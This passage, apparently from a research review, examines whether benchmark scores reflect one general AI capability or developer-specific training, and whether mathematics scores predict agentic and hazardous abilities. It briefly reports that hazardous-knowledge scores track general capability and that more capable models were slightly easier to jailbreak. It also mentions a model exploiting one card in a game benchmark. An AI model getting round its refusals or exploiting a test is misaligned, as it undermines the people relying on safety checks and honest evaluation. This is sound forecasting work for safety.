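| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
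| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 80% | 97% |

A model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the formula is the purest form of the "deep" view. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities and that they chose one for simplicity. The formula still predicts scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) was 0.81. It predicted scores less well on some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

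The same formula can predict a model's score on other work from its mathematics score. Suppose a mathematics test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 73%. Its capability is then about 150. On a software test with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope, it should score about 38%. This prediction works only if the same capability determines both scores.

Epoch AI's mathematics-only version of the index offers a partial check. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how this version keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates each model's capability from mathematics scores alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of the general index, which is less than a month of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a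 year. Earlier Claude models had larger gaps, and some agreement is inevitable because the mathematics scores also count towards the general index.

### Long tasks and the general factor

The fourth premise matters most for safety. Ho and colleagues tested its agentic half with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Epoch AI reported that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

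Scores on FrontierMath's closed problems alone were an even better predictor of the length of task a model could complete, with an R² of 0.97. At face value, this is the most impressive figure in favour of mathematics as a proxy, but it comes from only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues warn that a very high R² is easy to get from so few.

Results for the other benchmarks are also a reason for caution. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have. Fixing software is much closer to METR's tasks than mathematics is, so the contrast is more likely due to small samples than to mathematics really being a much better guide. The result for the combined index is more reliable because it used about twice as many models as the best single benchmarks did.

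### Hazardous knowledge

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They ran a principal component analysis on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, and used the first component as each model's capabilities score. This component explained 70.8% of the variance for 26 chat models. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

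One of these was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The correlations were strong, at −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. They are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, and models lost points for knowing hazardous answers. More capable models therefore knew more hazardous material. The average correlation between two of the ordinary benchmarks was only 0.675, although a combined score usually correlates better with other tests than a single benchmark does.

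This is good evidence that hazardous knowledge loads on the general factor, at least among models from 2024 and earlier that differed greatly in size. It is weaker evidence about the ability to do harm, because a model can answer questions about how an attack works and still fail to carry one out.

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, tracked general capability much less closely. The correlations ranged from −0.284 to −0.428, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. The general factor therefore predicts a model's compliance with requests much less well than it predicts the model's knowledge.

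Mathematical ability may also be more closely related to hazardous knowledge than to agentic ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, scores capability on four axes instead of one. FrontierMath falls on the same axis as the WMDP questions on chemistry and biology, while long agentic tasks have their own axis. The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-axis model did. Some of the improvement probably comes from the human test-takers in the data, because some puzzles are easy for humans but hard for models, so no single scale fits both groups.

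The ECI provides little evidence about hacking ability because it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index.

### Forecasting agents from a general score

A general factor should predict unseen results. Pimpale and colleagues tested this on 38 models and six benchmarks, one made up of the hardest MATH problems. They divided the models into four groups by release date and used curves fitted to earlier groups to predict the next group's scores. For each benchmark they predicted, they computed the first component from only the other five.

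The typical error was 0.068, or about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.146 for predictions from release date alone and 0.102 for predictions from training compute. The general score therefore contained information beyond a model's release date or training compute. But none of the six benchmarks was agentic, so this backtest supports the first two premises more than the fourth.

For agentic benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues switched to a different predictor, chat ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Ratings were available for nearly all leading models and had done almost as well in the backtest, with an error of 0.080. In early 2025 they extended the trend in ratings over time and converted the projected ratings into agent scores for January 2026. They made one forecast for a simple set-up and another for the best public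 scaffolding:

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best public scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |

The gap between the two software forecasts shows how much a model's score depends on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one, so knowing its general ability exactly would not have been enough to predict what it could do as an agent.

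Mathematics played only a small part in these predictions. It was one of six benchmarks in the backtest, and the agent forecasts used chat ratings rather than any of those benchmarks directly. Their success or failure tests whether a broad measure of ability can predict agentic work, and is less direct evidence about whether a mathematics score can.

The hacking forecast was too cautious. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best set-ups to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, about eight months before the central estimate, and the model essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might progress faster than their method allowed for.

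## The case that scores follow what developers train for

Benchmark scores would also correlate if AI models had no general ability. A company that wants to sell one model to programmers, students and lawyers has to make it good at all their work, and it can pay for separate training in each subject. Its scores will then rise together from release to release, even if training in one subject doesn't improve the others. Greg Burnham, who described the "deep" world for Epoch AI, calls this the "contingent" world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, fits it well because it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

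If scores follow what developers train for, a developer could build a model that excels at mathematics without making it better at hacking, or a model that is dangerous at hacking but has an unremarkable mathematics score. Mathematics scores would then track hacking ability only while developers kept training models for both.

### Why benchmark tables look alike in both worlds

A few lines of algebra show how a contingent world can produce a general factor. Let a model's score on benchmark j be

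S_j = B + U_j

where B reflects how much its developer spends on training across the board, and U_j is everything specific to that benchmark, such as the quality of the data the developer bought for it. If the U terms are unrelated to B and to each other, and all vary equally, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(U)).

If the variance of B is 2.7 times that of each specific term, the correlation between benchmarks is 2.7/3.7, or 0.73, which matches the median Epoch AI found across its benchmarks. With 15 benchmarks, the first component would then explain 75% of the variance. The general factor in this example is money, but principal component analysis can't distinguish money from ability because it uses only the scores.

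Psychologists have faced this problem since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson argued that g could arise from tests that draw on overlapping sets of small, separate abilities. Krakauer gives further reasons to expect something similar in AI: developers design each model to beat the last one, train nearly all of them on overlapping internet text, and optimise them for benchmarks they know in advance. Krakauer also cites an argument by François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, that enough training data can make a model skilled at a task without giving it any general capacity to reason. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that developers can now train towards any benchmark fairly easily unless its contents keep changing unpredictably.

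Alternatively, the benchmarks may be too alike. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, all ten benchmarks loaded above 0.76 on a single factor. The researchers saw this as evidence of a general capability but also as a weakness of current testing, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. A factor found in ten similar tests may not extend to persuasion or breaking into networks.

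Supporters of a general factor can show that it reflects more than the passage of time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores against release dates for each of five benchmarks, then measured how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After removing this trend, all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Models that were above the trend in mathematics therefore tended to be above it in other subjects too. But a company that outspends its rivals in a given year will also be above the trend on everything, so this doesn't rule out the contingent world.

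### The "Claudiness" component

If developers do choose which abilities to pay for, their different priorities should leave a trace in the scores. Burnham looked for one in the second principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model while being uncorrelated with the first. These benchmarks had the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
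|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

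A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and the hardest mathematics, than its general ability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and Burnham suggests that its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics because it had not invested in that separately. This fits the contingent view, since if one ability determined performance in every area, a company that led in agentic work should also have led in mathematics.

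The evidence is weak, as Burnham acknowledges. The component is only borderline significant when compared with random data. Two of its three large negative weights belong to visual tests, and neither competition mathematics nor the easier tiers of FrontierMath appear in the list. The component may therefore reflect vision more than mathematics. Filling gaps in the table with scores from similar models could also have made models from the same company look more alike than they are.

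Burnham thinks developers' spending is better evidence for the contingent world. Developers spend heavily on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if training in one field improved all the others. But this spending would also make sense in a deep world if specialised practice were a good way to raise general ability.

Krakauer also found that, after removing the general component, the two mathematics benchmarks correlated with different tests. MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.59), while GSM8K correlated with HumanEval, a test of writing short programs (0.53). GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were negatively correlated (−0.80). Hard mathematics and school arithmetic may therefore predict different things.

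Much of the negative correlation that Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden by the general factor is a product of arithmetic. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, what remains of each model's scores after removing the general factor must add up to about zero, so a model that is above average on one benchmark must be below average on others. That alone produces an average correlation of roughly −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The way the benchmarks group together is more informative than the negative signs, but it was unstable. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.13 among seven released in the following six months.

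### Claude's record in mathematics and software

Epoch AI's domain-specific indices show specialisation more directly by re-estimating a model's capability from one subject's benchmarks. Epoch AI explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, it should score about 62%, while a model with a mathematics index of 155 should score 50%.

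In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude models did better on software engineering benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than expected from their general index. The software advantage appeared in most generations and persisted in recent models, while the mathematics shortfall seemed to be closing, judging by Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These results agree with the Claudiness component, although they draw on much of the same data.

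Both views can explain the narrowing gap. Anthropic may have started to put more effort into mathematics training, or its models' general ability may have become strong enough to improve their mathematics too. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how Anthropic's mathematics training changed.

The size of the gap is still a good argument for the general-factor view. Five points is noticeable, but at the recent pace of 14 points a year it equals only about four months of general progress. A model's release date would usually predict its software ability better than whether its developer favoured software or mathematics. The gap matters more when comparing two models released in the same month.

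The domain indices can show one company's models falling behind or catching up, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than software across the industry, because Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. A single model's index can be noisy, since it requires scores on only two benchmarks in the domain.

### Four axes instead of one

The four-axis version of the ECI, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published in September 2026, separates mathematics from agentic work for models in general, not just for one company's. It gives each model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and predicts its score on a benchmark as

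c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))).

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, c is the score from guessing, and the loadings a₁ to a₄ set how much each ability counts. On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25, and a model whose weighted abilities add up to the difficulty should score 62.5%.

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most exclusively:

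| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Hazardous chemistry and biology questions from WMDP, GPQA science questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index (freelance projects), SWE-Bench Pro (software) |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests |

If scores follow what developers train for, mathematical ability would be a useful proxy for a model's knowledge of hazardous biology but a poor one for its ability to complete a long software project.

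The case for more than one axis is fairly strong. The lab compared versions of its model by the log probability each assigned to scores left out of the fit. The version with four axes scored about 1,000 points higher than the version with one, with a standard error of 33. Only about 107 of those points came from two added assumptions about how people and models compare, so most of the improvement came from the extra axes.

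The meaning of each axis is much less certain. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, an average of about six scores each, and many arrangements of abilities and loadings fit such sparse data equally well. Repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes, so the lab required human experts to be at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and assumed that each release in a family of models would probably improve on the last. With both assumptions, ten runs produced the same axes but two different sets of positions on the agentic axis for the human groups and 18 older or smaller models. Six runs gave one set and four gave the other, and both fit the scores equally well.

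FrontierMath also fits awkwardly on its axis, scientific knowledge and reasoning. The lab places every model since 2023 above every human group on this axis. Yet models scored under 2% on FrontierMath in November 2024, while its human comparison group of 40 exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts collectively solved 35%. Knowledge questions seem to determine most of a model's position on the axis, and the lab says they reward breadth of recall. The axis may therefore be a poor guide to what advanced mathematics has in common with other abilities.

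A general factor could also exist alongside the four axes. Krakauer describes the standard picture of human intelligence as a hierarchy, with the general factor, g, at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it. The four abilities of AI models could be related in the same way. The lab's results show that a single number loses information, but they don't show that developers can raise each ability without affecting the others.

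Another limitation is that the formula adds abilities together, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. In practice, a hacker with excellent technical knowledge who cannot plan may get nowhere. The lab tried a version in which a task requires all its abilities at once, but its fit did not converge.

### Agentic skills within mathematics

Mathematics itself involves planning and correcting mistakes, so a model's final score could hide differences in these skills. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, built a benchmark, AgenticMathBench, to measure them separately. It has three parts:

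- Planning tasks ask a model to choose the skills a problem needs, outline a whole solution, or decide on the next step in a solution that is already under way.
- Action tasks ask it to carry out one operation, such as a calculation, a translation into Lean or the application of a theorem. There are eight kinds, each with more than 1,000 questions.
- Feedback tasks ask it to judge whether a solution is correct, find the first error and suggest a repair.

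To get reference solutions for the planning tasks, Kuang and colleagues had an AI agent work through 1,372 competition-level problems step by step. They discarded solutions with wrong answers, had two people check the reasoning in the rest, and removed those that were too short or used only one skill. This left 237 solutions, or 17.3%. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, marked answers that a program could not compare directly. On a sample of 100, it agreed with human markers 85% of the time.

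Kuang and colleagues compared the results of seven models with their scores on ordinary mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH | Action | Feedback | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 89.3 | 53.7 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 48.3 | 34.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 64.5 | 29.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.5 | 98.0 | 84.5 | 21.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 20.0 | 85.9 | 30.5 | 27.2 | 30.2 |
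| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 90.6 | 67.4 | 40.9 | 46.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0 | 82.6 | 53.7 | 46.7 | 33.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.7 had the same AIME score, but Gemini did much better on feedback and action. Llama 4 Maverick had the best planning score of the seven models despite solving only 16% of the AIME problems. Across the seven, the rank correlation of AIME scores was 0.65 with action, 0.34 with feedback and −0.02 with planning. These figures suggest that a good mathematics score indicates that a model can carry out steps, but not that it can choose them. However, seven models are too few for a confident conclusion, and Kuang and colleagues selected them as typical examples from a larger group.

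The planning column covers only choosing the next step. When models had to outline a whole solution, GPT-5.2 scored 85.1, Gemini 3 Pro 66.2 and GLM-4.7 8.3. Using these scores raises the rank correlation with the AIME from −0.02 to 0.29, so the apparent lack of a relationship depends partly on the choice of planning task.

Kuang and colleagues suggest that training for final answers encourages models to skip steps. In one example, a partial solution has factored an equation and found that the product of two expressions is zero. The next step is to consider each factor separately, but several models multiplied the expressions out again or jumped straight to an answer. Multiplying out is a planning error, but a capable model may have jumped to the answer because it did not need the intermediate step, and it would still lose marks.

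Some of the low scores probably reflect a failure to follow the test's instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 6.0% on the calculation task but solved 85.9% of the MATH problems, which it could hardly have done without being able to calculate. Kuang and colleagues checked near-zero scores by hand and concluded that they reflected real limitations rather than marking errors. Failing to give an answer in the required form is a real limitation for an agent, which has to issue exact commands to its tools, but it isn't evidence of poor planning.

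The feedback scores also have problems. They match an average of three scores, one for judging correctness and two for suggesting repairs, and leave out the task of finding the error. Judging correctness is a yes-or-no question. Every model scored between 44% and 57% on it, close to what guessing would give if right and wrong solutions were equally common, so this score adds little except noise to the average.

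More fundamentally, no model in this study used tools or acted in an environment that could change. Someone who believes in a general factor could therefore accept every number in the table and still expect mathematics scores to predict performance on agentic tasks. The study is evidence that models with different strengths can reach similar mathematics scores, but it is weaker evidence that those strengths carry over to work outside mathematics.

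### Mathematics scores before agent training

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared base models' scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, an agentic test of fixing software, and found only a weak correlation. Base models have finished their initial training on text but not the later training that turns them into assistants and agents. General knowledge was no better as a predictor. Six models with almost the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, differed by 30 percentage points at fixing software.

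The contingent view's explanation is that agentic ability depends largely on what developers do after the initial training. However, the base models also had very similar scores on general benchmarks, and a test that barely separates models can't predict much about them. Qin and colleagues got better predictions by turning records of agents' work into questions for base models, such as choosing the next step in a software repair. This suggests that base models already differ in ways that matter for agentic work, and that GSM8K doesn't measure those differences well.

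### Testing models on something unusual

Burnham proposed distinguishing a deep world from a contingent one by testing models on something unusual that developers are unlikely to have trained them for. Scores should follow general capability in a deep world, while in a contingent world models with very different general scores might do equally badly. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks that make leading models look bad also tend to attract attention, which could distort impressions of how often general ability fails to carry over.

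Epoch AI has since built such a test, *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), which consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity, the prompts and the models' responses secret so that developers can't easily prepare for the test. The set-up resembles that of Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), which uses newly generated chess positions. If developers had trained their models only for chess, the models should have improved at chess but not at the secret game.

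Early results suggest that models' abilities generalise a fair amount. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at the secret game, though it seems unlikely that anyone trained them on it. When rebuilding large software packages from scratch, models also do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in popular ones. Neither task is completely unfamiliar, since the game is a variant of a famous one and obscure programming languages share many ideas with common ones.

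Progress on an obscure board game has been less steady. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play a wilderness adventure game ten times, taking notes as they go, and counts the better of the last two attempts. In early experiments, models scored well below an expert human and barely improved with practice. Leading models began to score above the median human on average with the release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra's first results depended partly on exploiting one powerful card, so Epoch AI banned the card and reran the test. This late jump could come from rising general ability, but it could also come from more training on long tasks that involve keeping notes.

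To use these games as Burnham proposed, researchers would need to compare scores on them with a measure of general capability that excludes them. The ECI no longer qualifies, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the secret game, the chess puzzles and Earthborne Rangers among the 59 benchmarks used to calculate it. Epoch AI could recalculate the index without each game in turn and check how well it predicted the missing scores. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show how far general ability extends to work where success is harder to check, which Epoch AI considers much less clear.

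## Whether the correlation holds among similar models

Mathematics scores and agentic scores have both risen greatly since 2019. This could be because one ability drives every score, or because developers have trained models for both skills. The two explanations have different implications for models released at around the same time. If one ability drives every score, the best model at mathematics should usually be among the best agents too. If scores depend on what developers train for, that will happen only when the same developers have trained for both. A correlation across many years of models partly reflects newer models beating older ones at both, which is expected under either explanation.

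### Old models and new ones

GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. A leading 2026 model has been trained with far more data and computing power, and also with reinforcement learning and practice using tools. It will beat GPT-2 XL at school arithmetic, fixing software and almost any other test, whether or not these skills are related.

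Epoch AI illustrates its warning about release dates with METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its results can differ more from those of other tests. Epoch AI adds that the models tested on each benchmark are not a random selection.

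Two tests can correlate strongly across old and new models even if their results are unrelated among models of the same age. Suppose five old models and five new ones take two tests, and every new model beats every old one on both. Within each group, the order on one test is unrelated to the order on the other. The rank correlation across all ten models will still average 0.76, slightly above the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's figure could have arisen the same way, though this example doesn't prove that it did.

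Release date strongly predicts general ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two across 757 models.

### Removing the effect of release date

Partial correlation estimates how closely two scores are related once a third variable is held fixed. For a mathematics score x, an agentic score y and release date t, the formula is

r(xy, given t) = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)).

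Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.70 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.80 with release date. The numerator is 0.70 − 0.64, or 0.06, and the denominator is 0.36, so the partial correlation is about 0.17. Most of the apparent relationship came from both scores tending to be higher for newer models.

The result is sensitive to how strongly each score correlates with release date. If those correlations were only 0.60, controlling for release date would reduce the 0.70 correlation between the scores to 0.53.

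The correlation has fallen less in real data than in the first illustration. Without the time trend, the average correlation between Krakauer's five benchmarks, none of which was agentic, was still 0.71. The published average with the trend included is 0.82, which is probably too low, since the other results for the same benchmarks imply about 0.87. With the trend removed, the correlation was 0.86 between MATH and the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but only 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

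Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment with newer models and included agentic tests. Zhu used 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) from the firm Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. All had scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which measured professional work or tool use. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance before the adjustment and 59.6% afterwards.

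That is a fall of about a fifth, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. So release date could explain anywhere from almost none of the general factor's dominance to a large part of it.

Holding release date fixed may also correct too much. New models score higher partly because they are more capable, and the adjustment removes that improvement along with any coincidence of timing. Someone who believes in the general factor could accept a partial correlation of 0.17 and argue that release date was a proxy for general ability. The adjusted figure measures only how much a mathematics score adds for someone who already knows when the model came out.

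### Model size

Like release date, model size could produce a misleading correlation, since models with more parameters tend to do better at everything. Ryan Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor found in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size.

Kearns used 4,395 open models from a leaderboard that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Their scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes counting objects, detecting sarcasm and following a sequence of swaps. Kearns left out multi-step arithmetic, the task closest to a mathematics test, because some models had no score for it.

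An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, although it had no information about size. A curve based on the logarithm of the number of parameters explained 47% of the variation in models' positions on that factor. Kearns then built an alternative, the structured capabilities model, in which each of five abilities is

ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + a part that size does not explain.

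In a statistical model where scores rise with these abilities along an S-shaped curve, starting from the score that guessing would give, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

The change in the shape of the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A version of the model with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. This comparison doesn't support Kearns's conclusion that including size exposed the general factor as illusory.

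The evidence on fit is also mixed. Adding size improved two measures that balance accuracy against complexity, as expected of a variable that helps predict every score, but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit.

Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time. The method learned from the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the highest 20%, much as a forecaster extrapolates from weaker models to stronger ones. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for abilities estimated by principal component analysis. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task about ordering events in time.

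Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.561, about three times that of the structured model, so scores on other tasks contain a lot of information that size does not. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains a substantial part of the general factor in these older models, but probably not most of it.

Researchers can't easily repeat this check on frontier models because developers rarely publish parameter counts. Zhu tried estimates of training compute for 58 models and found that they added little beyond release date.

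### Comparing only strong models

Even a relationship that has nothing to do with release date or size looks weaker among models of similar ability. The standard correction for range restriction is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

where r is the correlation across all models and u is the spread (standard deviation) of mathematics scores in the smaller group, divided by the spread across all models. It assumes that agentic scores follow a straight line against mathematics scores, with the same amount of scatter at every level.

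If the correlation is 0.70 across all models and a group of strong models has 30% of the full spread in mathematics scores, then u = 0.3. The numerator is 0.21 and the denominator is about 0.74, so the correlation within the group is about 0.28. An extra point in mathematics still goes with the same average gain on the agentic test, but the strong models differ by fewer points, so those gains are small compared with the scatter.

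If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.70 means that the model with the higher mathematics score also has the higher agentic score in about 75% of pairs. At a correlation of 0.28, this falls to 59%, while guessing would give 50%.

Range restriction and the adjustment for release date partly remove the same variation, because models released together often have similar ability. Applying both corrections to one figure would count some of the effect twice.

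Krakauer's results for separate release periods show how difficult it is to tell a real change from a narrower range. They cover GSM8K, MATH, a general knowledge test and a test of writing short programs:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 |

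The second period lasted only about a year but included both GPT-4 and the much weaker Llama 2 70B, so models from a short period can still differ widely in ability. By the last period, leading models were close to the maximum score on GSM8K, and a correlation based on four models can take almost any value by chance. Specialisation, saturation or chance could each have produced the correlation of 0.43.

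### Mathematics and agent tests among open models

Qin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of mathematics with agentic work among similar models, and their results give the least support for using mathematics as a proxy. Besides the weak relationship between GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified, they compared five general tests, including GSM8K and MATH, with four agentic ones: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (tasks at a computer's command line) and two simulations of customer service, for a shop and an airline. The correlations were weak, and most were negative.

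The base model of GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored below 80 on GSM8K, while those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92. The finished versions of all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Zhipu had included material meant for agents in GLM-4.5's early training, so the result fits the view that scores depend on what developers train for.

But the comparison could easily miss a real relationship. Most of the mathematics scores fell between 80 and 90, and a range that narrow would produce low correlations on its own. The sample was also small. Qin and colleagues list only 12 models, and they took the results from developers' own publications, with some missing. Even with results for all 12, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The negative correlations are therefore poor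 evidence that mathematics and agentic ability trade off against each other.

Another weakness is that the study compares base models' mathematics scores with finished models' agentic scores. Someone choosing between finished models would compare the finished models' mathematics scores, which could rank them differently. The study mainly shows that a base model's school mathematics score is a poor guide to how good an agent a developer will eventually make from it.

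*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that a small sample can mislead. Its comparison of agent-safety benchmarks suggested a trade-off among seven models, but the trade-off disappeared in a panel of 18.

### Frontier models in 2026

Several 2026 studies compare stronger and more recent models, though they mostly use science questions or a general index instead of mathematics. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026. The correlation was 0.72, and 0.65 in a stricter set of 23 models. The two scores are therefore still clearly correlated among models released less than two years apart.

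The correlation is of little help in comparing the best models. The five that scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. Amin's fitted line predicts a difference of about 0.7 points between them on the science questions, but they differed by 9.1. The line's 95% prediction interval is 16 points either side, so a gap of 9 points is well within its normal error.

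Amin also found correlations above 0.87 within each company that had at least four models in the data, and attributes them to each company's training recipe. But a company's models were released at different times, so the time trend could explain much of the correlation. Test settings also matter, since the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, moved 7.8 points relative to the line when it ran with more computing power.

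When Zhu extracted three factors from data with release date removed, agentic tests grouped on one, academic knowledge on another, and CritPt, a test of research-level physics, on a third. The physics and agentic factors correlated at 0.67. Together with the factor loadings, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between CritPt and GDPval, which tests professional work such as reports and presentations. If research-level mathematics behaves like research-level physics, its correlation with agentic work is not just a result of both improving over time. The three-way division is exploratory, though, because the statistical rule Zhu had chosen in advance supported only one factor.

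Other comparisons give moderate or unstable figures. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of agentic work with images, reports a rank correlation of 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, based on 150 of its questions. Its spatial planning tasks had a much higher correlation, 0.895, with an interactive test of similar skills across 12 models. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which has AI agents study the inner workings of other models, found a rank correlation of 0.80 with Artificial Analysis's general index. That figure comes from four models with one neighbouring pair out of order, and a random ranking would give a correlation at least this high 17% of the time (4 of 24 possible orders).

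Top models' scores can also diverge between two agentic tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares current coding agents on two software benchmarks. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored within 0.9 points of each other on one and 34.8 points apart on the other. The benchmarks used different tasks, software and scoring rules, so the comparison is only indicative. Still, a mismatch between a mathematics score and a single agentic score is weak evidence that mathematics is a separate ability, because scores on two software engineering tests can diverge just as much.

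### Comparing this month's models and forecasting across years

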